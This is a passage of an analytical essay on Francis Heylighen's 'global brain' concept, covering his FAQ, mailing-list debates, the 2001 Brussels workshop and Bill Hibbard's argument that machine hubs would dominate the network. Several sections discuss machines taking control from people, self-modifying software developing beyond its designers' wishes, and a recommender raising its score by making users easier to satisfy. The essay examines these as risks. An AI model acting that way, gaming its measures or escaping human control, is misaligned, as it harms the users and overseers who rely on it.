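He compares control of the global brain to control of a market. Consumer demand steers what companies produce, and no market decides to disobey its customers. But he concedes that markets also produce booms, busts, inequality and pollution, which governments have to limit through regulation, taxes and subsidies. He thinks the global brain may likewise need occasional changes to its standards or new safeguards in its algorithms.

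This concession largely undoes the argument. People make up a market and could all stop buying, but this has never been enough to prevent a crash. Control comes from institutions that can overrule the market. The market analogy therefore supports regulating the global brain, and gives no reason to think that having people in it will make it safe.

Heylighen suggests a supranational regulator representing all users, such as the World Wide Web Consortium. The consortium is an odd model, because its members are mostly companies and other organisations, and its technical standards are voluntary. Heylighen expects the global brain's full reasons for a decision to be too complex for any one person to grasp, though he thinks it should be able to explain the most important ones. This doesn't worry him, since nobody fully understands society either. But a regulator would need to notice when something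 was going wrong, and this complexity would make that harder.

### Whose goals would it follow?

Heylighen uses the market again to explain the global brain's goals. He says a market's overall goal is to satisfy demand, which he defines as what the public collectively desires. Similarly, the global brain would have the same goals as humanity. It would also serve individual tastes, bringing more early jazz to one person and more baroque music to another.

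In economics, though, demand means what people are willing and able to pay for. A starving person with no money therefore adds almost nothing to the demand for food. A market can work as designed and still neglect the people in greatest need, which is part of the inequality that Heylighen mentions.

In the learning web, influence would have depended on use instead of money, so people who browsed more would have had more of it. Heylighen says in the FAQ that, to protect privacy, the algorithms should not record who made each move between pages. This is sensible, but the system then could not distinguish a hundred people who follow a link once from one person who follows it a hundred times. A company or political group could make its goals count for more than everyone else's by sending large amounts of false traffic.

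Two of his answers conflict on pollution. In one, he calls it a side effect that markets fail to control by themselves. In another, he says that if the public wants less pollution, the global brain will lead it to cleaner products. But the same person can want clean air and still buy the cheaper, dirtier car, knowing that one car makes almost no difference. A system that learns from purchases will learn that this person likes dirty cars. It would have to ask people what they want for society as a whole, much as a vote does.

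The music example avoids this difficulty because one person can listen to jazz while another listens to baroque. But people share one climate, and they must live under common laws even when they disagree about them. Heylighen acknowledged in the FAQ that people would have to agree on concrete policies to tackle global warming. If humanity has goals on such questions only after people agree, however, the network cannot simply infer those goals from everyone's behaviour.

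### Would machines replace people?

The FAQ also covers the older fear that artificial creatures will destroy their makers. Heylighen traces it from Karel Čapek, whose work introduced the word "robot", to a then-recent *Wired* article by Bill Joy. He calls such scenarios groundless from a global brain perspective. He argues that evolution keeps what works and builds on it, so our descendants will expand and modify the human brain but won't replace it with something completely different, such as computer hardware. In his view, a brain plus something else will always be greater than that other thing alone, and control will always remain in human hands.

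Evolution reuses a great deal, but it also discards features that are no longer useful enough to keep. Cave fish have lost their eyes, and snakes their legs. Technology is even less conservative, since engineers can start again from a new design, as they did when they built cars to replace horses.

The claim about addition holds only if the brain costs nothing to include. Write V(M) for what a machine can achieve alone, b for what a person adds, and c for the cost of including that person, such as the time spent waiting for a decision. Then

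V(M with person) = V(M) + b − c

which is greater than V(M) only when b is greater than c. In 2000, people could do so much that computers could not that b was very large for almost any task. It shrinks as machines learn to do those things, while c may grow, because a faster machine loses more by waiting. Whether a person is worth including therefore depends on the machine and the task, so the word "always" is unjustified.

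Even if the human brain survives as part of the new system, people may not control that system. The bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, have survived for more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live independently. Turchin's theory makes the problem worse for Heylighen, who writes in the FAQ that human brains are the tested building blocks of the next metasystem transition. If they are, the theory gives some reason to expect that they will be controlled.

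Heylighen was confident that machines would not take over, but he ends this answer by saying that humanity's self-destruction "remains a real possibility". Goertzel did not share his confidence about machines. In 2011 he told Heylighen that he expected artificial minds to eventually dominate the global brain and then outgrow its human part.

### An exception for software that improves itself

Heylighen's FAQ answer about consciousness makes an important exception to all this for the global brain in the narrow sense. Its algorithms could not monitor their own working in 2000, but he sees no obstacle in principle to giving them that ability. If people do so, he writes, they will have to become more aware of the dangers to make sure that the software doesn't develop in ways they don't want.

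The argument that people control the global brain because they are its parts applies to the wide sense, but not to a program that rewrites itself. Heylighen evidently saw this, because here he treats safety as something people still have to achieve, though he does not say how. The passage comes close to the problem Yudkowsky was taking up at about the same time under the name Friendly AI, but Heylighen mentions it only briefly, in an answer about whether the global brain will be conscious.

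He regarded self-improvement as a useful feature. In the interview for H+ Magazine he described a modest version that he called second-order learning. A second-order system would try several values for each of the learning web's bonuses instead of fixing them in advance. It would compare the resulting recommendations with what satisfied users and keep the values that worked best.

A program that adjusts a few numbers is very far from Good's intelligence explosion, but even this one shows why the exception matters. Satisfaction is easy to measure badly, and a program could raise its score by finding better pages or by making people easier to satisfy. Its designers would have to rule out the second method, and pointing out that the users were part of the system would not be enough.

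### Diversity and the hive

Many people associated the word "superorganism" with ant colonies or the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who share one mind. Heylighen answered that a collective whose members all thought alike would be stupid. He made this argument in the FAQ and at greater length in *The superorganism*, a March 2000 essay on Principia Cybernetica Web. If everyone made the same choices, the global brain would be no smarter than one person. Even an ant colony needs some ants to leave the usual trails, or it starves when its known food sources run out.

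He supports this with the law of requisite variety, from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A system can only cope with many kinds of disturbance if it has many kinds of response. In the simplest case, where any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

A system with 4 responses to 12 disturbances will end up in at least 3 different states, whichever responses it chooses. It needs 12 responses to stay in a single desired state. Heylighen infers from this that the superorganism should let individuals develop freely and choose their own paths.

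The law is sound, but it concerns the variety of responses and doesn't address who chooses them. A human body has about 200 cell types and responds to an enormous range of conditions, yet none of its cells chose its job. A society could likewise get variety by assigning people to very different roles, or by using software. The argument works well against the Borg, who are all alike, but does little to rule out a varied society whose members have no say.

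Inefficiency also does not prevent something from happening. Heylighen explains in his essay that the Soviet economy lacked feedback, so its planners could not work out how many left shoes people needed, and that this contributed to its collapse. But the Soviet Union lasted about seventy years against more successful rivals, and a single global brain would have no rivals to outcompete it if it became uniform.

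Diversity is better understood as a requirement for a good global brain. The conformity that Heylighen discussed in 1996 could work against it, and the group would have needed a way to measure whether the tendency toward diversity or conformity was stronger.

### The argument over freedom

Goertzel thought the list's most interesting discussions were about freedom, and he preserved part of one from November 1999. Leor Gruendlinger wrote that before he joined a "cyber-brain" and risked dying of a software bug, he would like to keep his autonomy, or at least lose it in stages. He suggested that people would want proof that the system could look after them before they let a chip alter their senses. Steve Wishnevsky replied that bureaucracies, churches and empires had for thousands of years been minds larger and more permanent than a human's.

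Goertzel objected that a bureaucracy is much less intensely conscious than a person. This seems beside the point, since empires have deprived people of freedom without being conscious at all. He then asked, more usefully, how much control the new system would have, and whether it might produce ideas so quickly that people's own ideas "barely get any time in our minds".

In June 2000 Goertzel raised another worry, that human bodies are adapted to nature and would never suit a life among computers. Heylighen answered that the Internet would adapt to people faster than they would adapt to it. Computers had already replaced long lists of file names with icons that people could drag, which suit the way human minds work. He was right about interfaces, but a network that fits human instincts can also exploit them more easily.

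In the FAQ, Heylighen compares the network's rules to traffic laws. Having to drive on the right barely limits anyone's freedom, and it makes travel easier for everyone. He thinks common rules will mainly limit governments and corporations, which will lose some of their power to censor. He later made the same case in *The Global Superorganism*, where he predicted greater autonomy for individuals and a decline of hierarchies.

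Traffic laws are an unusually easy case, because hardly anyone cares which side of the road they drive on as long as everyone uses the same one. A limit on carbon dioxide, Heylighen's own example of a law the global brain might adopt, costs some people much more than others. He accepts that people would have to obey such laws, but says that similar and probably more rigid ones would have existed without a global brain. He gives no evidence for this, though it may be true. His 2011 complaints about the secrecy of Google and Amazon suggest that his forecast about corporations was inaccurate.

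By then he had a simpler answer, which he gave Goertzel in the H+ Magazine interview. He said people would get as much or as little freedom from the global brain as they wanted. They could take the first recommendation, or think for themselves and explore an unlimited list. Any influence on them would be unconscious, he argued, only because they hadn't made the effort to become aware of it.

Goertzel thought a mature global brain would influence people differently from their existing surroundings, which are fairly chaotic and push them in many directions. A highly organised system with its own goals could push them consistently in one direction. He said people might feel just as free, because they are very good at telling themselves a story about their freedom.

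Heylighen replied that the present environment is less chaotic than it looks. People use forks, obey spelling rules and believe that murder is bad, mostly without having thought about it. He estimated that they get over 99.9 per cent of their beliefs from others, and concluded that culture already limits freedom very strongly. He thought the global brain might even be an improvement, because it could record the information behind its suggestions, whereas people cannot look up the reasons behind their culture's rules. He admitted that a faster system would leave people less time to question it, but he had little fear of becoming its slave because he had questioned everything since he was 14.

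The comparison with culture is fair and shows that influence is nothing new, but it doesn't address Goertzel's point about coherence. The owner of a ranking can change it overnight, which no one can do to a whole culture. Effort alone also seems unlikely to protect people, since most participants in the later experiment on X noticed nothing.

Goertzel also noticed that Heylighen's confidence came from a personality formed before the Internet mattered much. A society that grew up inside the global brain might produce fewer people who question everything. He wasn't sure, since the Internet had so far helped eccentrics as well as crowds. It had given speakers of Lojban, an artificial language based on logic, a community they could not have had before, while the popular topics on Twitter made the global brain look stupid. He suspected the global brain might offer more freedom to the few who wanted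 it and lead nearly everyone else to stop wanting it. Everyone would then still have as much freedom as they wanted, so Heylighen's test could not detect the loss.

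## The Brussels workshop of July 2001

In July 2001 the Global Brain Group, which had talked by mailing list, met for a three-day workshop at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Heylighen organised it, partly at Goertzel's suggestion, as Goertzel told readers of H+ Magazine. According to the Global Brain Workshop's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), the organisers limited attendance to 30 people to make the discussions more intense. They hoped to agree on a definition of the global brain and begin planning a much larger conference in Silicon Valley for the following summer.

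The programme had twenty talks between 3 and 5 July, and each day ended with a discussion. Tuesday's talks covered what the global brain is and how it evolves. Wednesday's covered technology, including Bollen's experiments with the learning web and Goertzel's plan to put Webmind, an AI system, inside the network. On Thursday the speakers discussed how people could design and manage a global brain in practice.

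Agreement on a definition of the global brain was unlikely. Luis Rocha, a member of the organising committee, spoke over the workshop's webcast, and he gives the title of his talk in *The Global Brain and Adaptive Webs* as "The Global Brain is neither Global Nor a Brain".

The Global Brain Group (2001) published the abstracts with a long list of questions for discussion. Ten of the questions came under the heading "Avoiding possible dangers". Several repeated worries from Heylighen's FAQ, such as whether the global brain would restrict freedom, turn people into the Borg, escape control or replace humanity. Others concerned surveillance, the abuse of the technology for selfish purposes, and whether humanity and its global brain might become a "cancer" on the rest of the planet. Elsewhere on the list, the organisers asked whether anyone could prevent a global brain from developing, and who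 should control its development. They also asked how to avoid "scare stories", so they evidently saw some of the fears as a public relations problem.

Only one talk had safety in its title. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, did argue that machines would become the network's largest nodes and warned that companies and governments might give them selfish values. Parker Rossman, a retired scholar of higher education, asked whether linked supercomputers would make human minds obsolete, as the technologists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil expected. Most of these fears assume that a global brain can exist. On the first day, Heylighen argued that society had to develop one, while Bruce Edmonds argued that the Internet as a whole never could.

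### The case that society needs a brain

Heylighen began with the division of labour. People and firms that specialise and trade produce more than those that do everything themselves, so specialisation and exchange keep spreading. Goods, energy and information move through society with less and less friction. He credited this with increasing wealth, health, knowledge and freedom, but also saw three problems. People receive more messages and options than they can attend to, an event in one place affects many others, and a small disturbance can grow through feedback into a catastrophe.

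A simple calculation shows why the last of these is so dangerous. Suppose that each failure in a network causes r further failures on average. If r is less than 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 100 when r is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the failures may continue until little is left to break. A small increase in connection may therefore make a society much more fragile if r is already close to 1.

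Heylighen concluded that society needed control at the global level, the equivalent of a central nervous system. A global brain would filter information for individuals, follow chains of cause and effect through society, and redirect them where necessary. It would also help people agree on shared values. He thought most of this system was emerging by itself, but that the hardest problems would also require deliberate agreements, such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

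Heylighen's diagnosis was good. He named infectious disease and financial collapse among the dangers, and the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic later spread in much the way he described. But central banks and national governments handled most of the response to both, and a society's need for something does not guarantee that it will get it. A network that lets people react faster also lets rumours and panic travel faster, so the remedy may raise r as well as lower it.

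### The case that the Internet cannot become one

Edmonds, who worked at the Centre for Policy Modelling at Manchester Metropolitan University, argued that natural selection cannot give the Internet a brain. Brains help animals adapt to their surroundings, and presumably evolved because animals with brains did better than animals without them. This kind of evolution needs units that copy themselves, vary, and survive or disappear according to how well they do. There is only one Internet, and it has no offspring or competitors.

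Ideas, programs and many other things compete inside the Internet, but Edmonds thought this would not help, because no process inside a culture, however sophisticated, can make the culture itself evolve. A culture could evolve only as one member of a population of cultures. Parts of the Internet might develop brains if they became distinct units that could reliably copy themselves, and he expected users' need for information to drive this. But the units would have to become quite complex before a brain was a net benefit to them. If engineers instead tried to design intelligence into the whole network, he wrote, "what you will get is a computer".

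A simulation presented on the Wednesday suggests that even the parts of a global brain might not become intelligent. Goertzel, Yuri Macklakov and Vladimir Red'ko let simple software agents evolve in a model of the Internet. The agents could communicate in three ways, learn through neural networks and exchange information with friends, but they made no real use of these abilities. When food was plentiful, they settled into spending 80 per cent of their time mating and 20 per cent solving tasks to get food. Copying and selection are therefore not enough to produce intelligence if the environment doesn't reward it, as it didn't in this model.

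Edmonds's argument is convincing about natural selection but weaker about design. Engineers built aircraft without breeding them, even though flight in birds evolved. His answer was that design produces computation, not intelligence. Today's language models make that hard to maintain, because their developers did not need a population of self-copying machines. But the developers trained the models on examples instead of specifying their abilities in detail, and to that extent Edmonds was right that intelligence would require people to give up detailed design.

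His abstract also implies a warning, though he did not present it as one. Individuals that evolve separately within a community improve their own position and slightly harm the community, whereas evolution acting on the whole community partly sacrifices the individuals. People should therefore be glad that the Internet cannot become a brain in his sense, and worried if part of it could, such as the network of a single company or state. The result would be the rival global brains that Heylighen had thought unlikely, each with a reason to put its own success before the people inside it.

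### Competition between the parts

Six years before the workshop, Heylighen and Campbell (1995) had come close to Edmonds's position in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*. They used the term "node of selection" for a level at which whole systems survive or disappear. City-states and nations have plausibly been such nodes, since they compete with one another. But Heylighen and Campbell found no obvious node at the level of the whole world, so they were sceptical of Turchin's prediction that nations would inevitably join under one government.

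They used trees in a forest to explain the difficulty. A tree that grows taller takes light from its neighbours, which then have to grow taller too. All the trees end up with about as much light as before, but they have used resources to grow wood and are more likely to blow over. The forest would do better if every tree stayed short, but any tree that stopped growing would be shaded by its neighbours.

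More generally, suppose that one member of a group gains an amount A, and let ΔF be the resulting change for the others. Heylighen and Campbell distinguish five cases:

| Change for the others | Combined result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ΔF > 0 | Gain of more than A | The alga and the fungus that together form a lichen |
| ΔF = 0 | Gain of A | Systems that do not affect each other |
| −A < ΔF < 0 | Gain of less than A | Animals that compete for only some of their food |
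| ΔF = −A | No change | A fox and a rabbit, which both "use" the rabbit's flesh |
| ΔF < −A | Loss | Trees racing for light |

A group does best in the first case, but its members tend to drift away from it, partly because a group has far more arrangements to try than an individual does. If each of n members can behave in k ways, the group has kⁿ possible arrangements, or about 10³⁰ for 100 members with two options each. The members will usually find ways to improve their own position long before the group finds a better arrangement, and they will keep doing so even if it finds one.

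This changes if all the members have to follow the same rule, because the group then has only as many possibilities as one member. Cells in a body achieve this by sharing their genes, and ants come close to it. Human beings have had to rely on weaker controls, and Heylighen and Campbell doubted that any of them would be enough for a large society:

- People watch and punish each other, but this works best in groups small enough for everyone to meet.
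- Religion and morality restrain people even when they are alone, but lose force as beliefs diverge.
- Law can cover millions of strangers, but no state can afford a policeman for every citizen.
- Markets coordinate supply and demand without a central planner, but they need law to make people keep their contracts.

They hoped that computer networks would spread beneficial beliefs around the world and make bureaucracies somewhat less rigid. But they felt they could safely predict only that individual and collective selfishness would create major obstacles and conflicts.

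The 1995 paper therefore supports Edmonds on whether a global brain will arise by itself. Trees need an agreement about height at least as much as society needs a global brain, but they have never evolved one. People, however, can make agreements deliberately, and they have created laws and treaties without any selection between rival planets. Heylighen's claim is reasonable if it means that global coordination is possible and would be useful, but not if it means that society "must evolve" a brain, as the title of his talk put it. The Kyoto Protocol, his own example of a global agreement, was already in trouble because the United States had rejected it in March 2001.

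### De Rosnay's threshold

Joël de Rosnay, the inventor of the cybiont, thought a global brain could emerge without competition. He borrowed a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had used it to explain how life might have begun. Kauffman imagined tying randomly chosen pairs of buttons together with thread, starting with many loose buttons. At first only small clusters form, but when the number of threads passes half the number of buttons, one giant cluster suddenly appears. De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links, and suggested that the Internet would change just as suddenly at about 0.5 links per site.

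The model has an exact solution for very large networks. If R is the number of links per site, the share S of sites in the giant cluster satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−2RS)

This gives the following results:

| Links per site (R) | Share of sites in the giant cluster (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 31% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 50 | Practically 100% |

The last row reflects de Rosnay's estimate that the Internet of 2001 already had 50 links per site, counting bookmarks and email addresses, which is a hundred times the threshold. If crossing the threshold were enough to produce a mind, one should have appeared long before the workshop.

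De Rosnay said that new properties would "certainly emerge" at 50 links per site, and he thought 500 would probably produce a new form of life that gradually became conscious of its own existence. In his own model, going from 50 links to 500 would change almost nothing, because nearly every site is already in the cluster at 50. The model also treats all links as random and usable in both directions, whereas a bookmark is useful only to the person who saved it.

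The threshold is real, but it only concerns connection. A telephone network or a set of buttons on a floor can pass it easily. Kauffman's argument about life depended on what the connected molecules did to each other, and de Rosnay would have needed a similar account of what sites and users do. Heylighen, who had complained about missing mechanisms before, later criticized de Rosnay and others for the same omission.

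Mayer-Kress considered a global brain's activity as well as its connections. He compared conferences to the groups of nerve cells that fire together when a brain perceives something, and hoped that electronic tools would allow much larger meetings. The biggest conferences had about 10,000 participants, and he put the scale of a global brain at 10 billion, a million times more.

In *Designing for the Emergence of a Global-scale Collective Intelligence*, George Pór (2001), a researcher at the business school INSEAD, preferred to call the web a global nervous system. He stressed that neither a nervous system nor a brain is the same as intelligence. He was more worried that connection would leave some people behind, and took up de Rosnay's comparison of fast and slow societies to a passenger on a high-speed train trying to exchange packages with a cyclist. The faster society may set standards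 that the slower one cannot meet, even though the two are connected.

### Kaplan's stock-picking trial

Craig Kaplan, who ran a California company called iQ, approached the subject through an experiment in *Forecasting Stock Prices Using Collective Intelligence* (2001). He thought a general problem-solving system built from many people was possible in theory, but that it would be hard in practice to state problems in a suitable form and divide them into parts. He therefore began with the easier task of combining opinions into decisions about which shares to trade.

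In *Collective intelligence*, a conference paper on the same trial, Kaplan (2001) predicted that the system would beat the main stock indices and would improve as more people took part. Over eleven trading days it beat the NASDAQ index by 12.40 per cent, the S&P 500 by 5.68 per cent and the Dow Jones by 2.25 per cent. It also did better when more people took part. Kaplan calculated that a random selection of NASDAQ shares would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of doing as well as the system.

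These margins depend heavily on the choice of index. If they are differences in percentage points, the Dow beat the NASDAQ by 12.40 − 2.25 = 10.15 points in those eleven days. The market was clearly volatile, and a portfolio that happened to avoid the worst technology shares would have looked very good next to the NASDAQ but fairly ordinary next to the Dow.

Luck is also large over such a short period. Suppose that a small portfolio's daily return differs from the index by chance alone, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over eleven days the standard deviation of the total difference is about

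2 × √11 ≈ 6.6 points

On this assumption the margins over the Dow and the S&P 500 are less than one standard deviation, and the margin over the NASDAQ is less than two. A real advantage of 0.1 points a day would be very valuable, but the group would need about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, for it to reach two standard deviations.

The comparison with random NASDAQ shares is better evidence, because it takes the fall in that market into account. But shares in the same industry tend to move together, so one lucky bet on an industry could explain the whole result. Kaplan himself said the system needed a longer test with more participants.

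Another problem is that Kaplan defined collective intelligence as a group's ability to make better decisions than its individual members. Beating an index does not show this, since some members might have beaten it by more. The finding about group size is more relevant, but eleven days offer few chances to compare large groups with small ones. According to a speaker biography published by ABET, an American body that accredits engineering courses, Kaplan's later company PredictWallStreet powered a fund that ranked among the top ten market-neutral hedge funds in 2018. This would be more impressive than the original trial, but one good year does not show how much of the result came from the crowd rather than from luck or the fund's other methods.

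Kaplan has since applied the idea to AI safety. In *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024), he calls superintelligence an existential threat unless its designers make it transparent, safe in design and aligned with human values, and he proposes using customised AI agents. iQ Company's *Selected AI, AGI, and SuperIntelligence Conference Presentations and Panel Discussions* summarises his view that a network of many human and AI agents may be the safest and fastest path to artificial general intelligence. The stock trial does not support the safety claim, because a group can pick good shares without being easy to control.

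### Warnings about a harmful brain

Anthony Judge worked in Brussels for the Union of International Associations, which Paul Otlet had helped to found. The workshop paper *Simulating a Global Brain* (Judge, McLaren and colleagues, 2001) described the Union's databases of more than 30,000 international organisations, 56,000 world problems and 32,000 strategies for dealing with them, with some 800,000 links between the entries. Judge and his colleagues treated this network as a working part of a global brain and compared the world's problems to that brain's "collective phobias, neuroses".

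The comparison is loose, because illiteracy, one of their examples of a problem, is something people suffer from and not a disordered thought. But it is a useful reminder that a brain can work badly, which the discussion of whether a global brain could exist had mostly ignored. Judge and colleagues pointed out that "global" can mean worldwide, unified or well integrated, and that a network may connect the whole world without being integrated. They also worried that people hold strong and incompatible views, while a coalition can usually act only on a picture that all its members accept, which is often too simple. A global brain that included everybody could not get help from someone outside it, as a person with delusions can from someone who does not share them.

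Vladimir Mokiy of the Informological Institute in Moscow gave the talk with safety in its title. He expected a global brain to produce illusions when working on problems beyond its ability, and he expected people to reject its answers even when they were sound. He also warned that nobody had worked out a "Global Ethics for the Global Brain". He thought that without shared principles for relations between its parts, a global brain could hinder the development of individuals and society.

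Mokiy derived all this from his own theory about how far the planet deviates from a "norm". His abstract gives no way to measure the norm or the deviation, so the theory adds little support to his warnings. They are more plausible without it, and confident wrong answers to hard questions have since become a familiar fault of language models. His remedy, a common worldview with "obvious and indisputable principles", is more doubtful. People dispute nearly all principles, and Heylighen and Campbell had explained why beliefs keep drifting apart in large societies. A worldview that nobody could question would also threaten diversity, which the organisers had listed as something to protect.

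Ivan Havel, a Czech scientist on the organising committee, was much less worried about illusions. In an essay for another conference, which the organisers included with the abstracts, he argued that human minds manage well enough despite being full of false and half-tested ideas, so a global brain should be able to cope too. This conclusion is hasty, because a person who misjudges the depth of a river soon finds out, whereas millions of people can share a false belief for years if somebody else suffers the consequences.

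The question of how to prevent a harmful global brain predated the Brussels workshop. The University of Calgary's *World Brain / World Mind Workshop* ran alongside the Ed-Media / Ed-Telecom conference in Calgary in June 1997. H. J. A. Goodman, an emeritus professor at the university, invited specialists from five or six countries to decide with the other participants how to "forestall the development of an undesirable organism", and what individuals and groups could do to help. The organisers described the world brain as already partly developed. If they were right, it was too late to decide against building one, and people would have to change a network they were coming to depend on.

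## Why machines would become the largest nodes: Hibbard's argument of 2001

Bill Hibbard gave the Brussels workshop a reason to think that people would not remain the most influential part of the network. Hibbard, in *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, assumed that minds have physical explanations, so that people will eventually build conscious machines. He expected these to develop in the Internet's servers, and he used the wiring of animal brains to work out what position they would occupy. His argument has six steps:

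1. A brain learns from feedback, which has to arrive while its nerve cells are still responding to whatever the feedback concerns. This requires a short average distance between cells.
2. In a network of N nodes with k links each, the average distance is at least about log(N) / log(k). A growing network can therefore keep its distances short only if its nodes gain links.
3. People cannot gain many. They can follow one or two conversations at a time and know only about 200 others well.
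4. A global brain that keeps growing must therefore include nodes with far more links than any person, and these will be machines.
5. Because of their size, the machines will have more influence than people over the global brain's values.
6. People can design the machines' values, whereas evolution produced their own.

If this is right, it undermines Heylighen's claim that people would control the global brain because they were part of it, since one machine can direct a network made up almost entirely of people.

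### Counting the steps

Hibbard uses "diameter" for the average shortest distance between two nodes. Network scientists usually call this the average path length, as in *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), and keep "diameter" for the longest of the shortest paths.

If 6 billion people stood in a line and each knew only their immediate neighbours, the average distance between two people would be (N + 1) / 3 steps, where N is the number of people, or about 2 billion. Real networks are irregular. Most of a person's friends may know each other, but a few also know people in distant parts of the network. A fairly small number of these distant links greatly shortens the average distance, which is called the small-world property.

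The formula in Hibbard's second step comes from counting how many people someone can reach. With k links each, one step reaches k people, two steps reach at most k², and d steps reach at most about kᵈ. Everyone is within reach once kᵈ is about N, so

d ≈ log(N) / log(k)

For 6 billion people with 200 links each, this gives 4.2. Hibbard cites an average distance of 2.6 for mammal brains. To match it, each person would need

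k = N^(1/2.6) ≈ 5,800 links

which is obviously too many. A single server that knew everybody would do better still. Any two people would be two steps apart, one to the server and one from it, so the average would be about 2.

The formula assumes that all nodes have the same number of links, so it does not cover the server. In a network where people are linked only to the server, the average node has about two links, and the formula would give 32 steps instead of 2. The distance is short despite the few links because the server is a hub, a node with vastly more links than the rest. Hibbard notes that the web already had hubs, since new pages tend to link to pages that are already popular. The number of pages with k links falls roughly as k^(−2.1), so pages with ten times as many links are about 126 times rarer. People have too little time and memory to become hubs on that scale.

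### Does learning need short distances?

Hibbard took the figure of 2.6 from a manuscript by D. Clark on the wiring of mammalian brains, and wrote that it held from mice to whales. He got the explanation about feedback from the physicist John Hopfield in a personal communication. Later estimates of brain wiring make the constant doubtful. For the distance to stay at 2.6, the number of connections per neuron must grow as N^0.38, where N is the number of neurons, so a cortex with a thousand times as many neurons needs about 14 times as many connections per neuron.

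Karbowski, in *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*, estimated that connections grow only as N^0.1, which would double them. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* derives growth of N^0.5, or about 32 times. The estimates differ because they assume different rates at which neurons thin out as brains get larger, and the rate depends on the animal. The densities in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* give an exponent of about 0.59 for rodents and 0.14 for primates. Connections therefore grow more than fast enough to keep the distance constant in rodents, but much too slowly in primates. Since large primates are not poor learners, learning probably doesn't depend on keeping the distance constant.

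Evidence from connections between whole brain regions supports the same conclusion. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) analysed scans of 201 animals and found that smaller brains were more efficient at sending signals along the shortest path, while larger brains were more efficient at spreading signals along many paths at once.

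Even if the rule held for brains, it would be hard to apply to a society, where the time each step takes matters at least as much as the number of steps. Six people who each forward an email within ten minutes deliver it sooner than two people who each wait a day.

Hibbard considered the objection that people, unlike neurons, can remember what they did and connect it with a result that arrives late. On a slide titled *But, Compute Out Time Delays?*, he answered that an unlimited distance would require unlimited memory. This is true, but the distance would be unlimited only if the number of people were too. With 200 links each, the human population would have to grow 200-fold, to 1.2 trillion, to add a single step. Hibbard gives no reason to think that four or five steps are already too many, as his argument requires.

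Short distances between members are also not enough to turn a group into a brain. *A cross-cultural dataset on the structure of social networks* (2026) reports a median average path length of 2.61 for sharing networks in small communities, almost exactly Hibbard's figure for mammals. The distances are this short because the communities are small.

### Distances in online social networks

In 2001 there was little evidence about the social distances between people, and Hibbard cited John Guare's play *Six Degrees of Separation* for the usual figure of six. The best-known measurement came from Stanley Milgram, who in the 1960s asked 296 volunteers to get a message to a stockholder near Boston by passing it only to people they knew. Just 64 of the messages arrived, through an average of 5.2 intermediaries, or 6.2 steps.

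Online networks later allowed researchers to calculate shortest paths directly. Backstrom, Boldi and colleagues (2011), in *Four Degrees of Separation*, measured distances among all 721 million active Facebook users, and compared them with earlier data from Facebook and from the chat service Microsoft Messenger. The last column applies Hibbard's formula to their figures:

| Network | Users | Average links | Average distance | log(N) / log(k) |
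|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger, June 2006 | 180 million | 14 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Facebook, January 2009 | 139 million | 89 | 5.26 | 4.2 |
| Facebook, May 2011 | 721 million | 190 | 4.74 | 3.9 |

This simple formula is fairly accurate. Its estimate is too low for Facebook because friends overlap, and slightly too high for Messenger, presumably because some users had far more contacts than others. The average of 190 friends is close to Hibbard's 200, although Facebook friends needn't know each other well. *How Far Removed Are You?* (2014) describes studies that found a limit on how many people a user of Facebook or Twitter can actively interact with, so the cap on human links seems to apply online too.

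Distances on Facebook nevertheless fell as the network grew. Facebook's *three and a half degrees of separation* (2016) gives an average distance of 4.57 among 1.59 billion users, more than twice the number of users in 2011. The average number of friends had doubled between 2009 and 2011, which would explain much of the earlier fall. But people who join a network also record friendships they already had, so nobody can tell from these data whether people became more closely connected or Facebook recorded more of their existing connections.

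Hibbard was right that people alone could not reach an average distance of 2.6. Boldi and Vigna (2012), in *Four Degrees of Separation, Really*, proved that the average distance between Facebook users could not fall below about 3.6, however their friendships were rearranged, if each user kept the same number of friends. Even if only the total number of friendships and Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends per person stayed fixed, the average could not fall below about 3.0.

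They also distinguish between the existence of a short path and someone's ability to find it. More than three-quarters of Milgram's messages never arrived, though most of the senders were probably only a few steps from the stockholder. This distinction supports Hibbard's server better than his own argument does, because a machine that knew everybody could tell people whom to ask, which would help them even if it didn't shorten any path.

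### Would the hub have to be a mind?

The web of 2001 already had a hub of the kind Hibbard described. He pointed out that Google linked to a large share of all web pages, which shortened the distance between them and helped people find information much faster. Google did this without being conscious or knowing anyone personally, so his own example shows that an index can shorten the distances in a network. A telephone exchange is another such hub.

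The network may not need very large hubs either. Boldi and Vigna removed the best-connected members from several networks until 30 per cent of the links were gone. In two social networks, LiveJournal and Orkut, the average distance rose by only 9 and 11 per cent. In a sample of the Indian web, where hubs are evidently much more important, it rose by 24 per cent, and many pages could no longer reach each other.

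Samoylenko, Aleja and colleagues (2022), in *Why are there six degrees of separation in a social network?*, suggest how people could keep distances short on their own. In their model, each person weighs the effort of keeping each link against the benefit of lying on the shortest paths between others. People add or change links until nobody can gain by doing so. At that point, at least one person has a number of links that grows as the cube root of the population and is within three steps of everyone else, so any two people are at most six steps apart, however large the population.

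For 6 billion people, the cube root is about 1,800. A busy politician could manage that many acquaintances, though not close ones. The model supports Hibbard's claim that some node has to keep growing, but at the present population that node could still be a person. The model doesn't fit Facebook exactly, since the most distant users in its main network were 41 steps apart in 2011. Such pairs were very rare, and *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011) puts 99.6 per cent of pairs within six steps.

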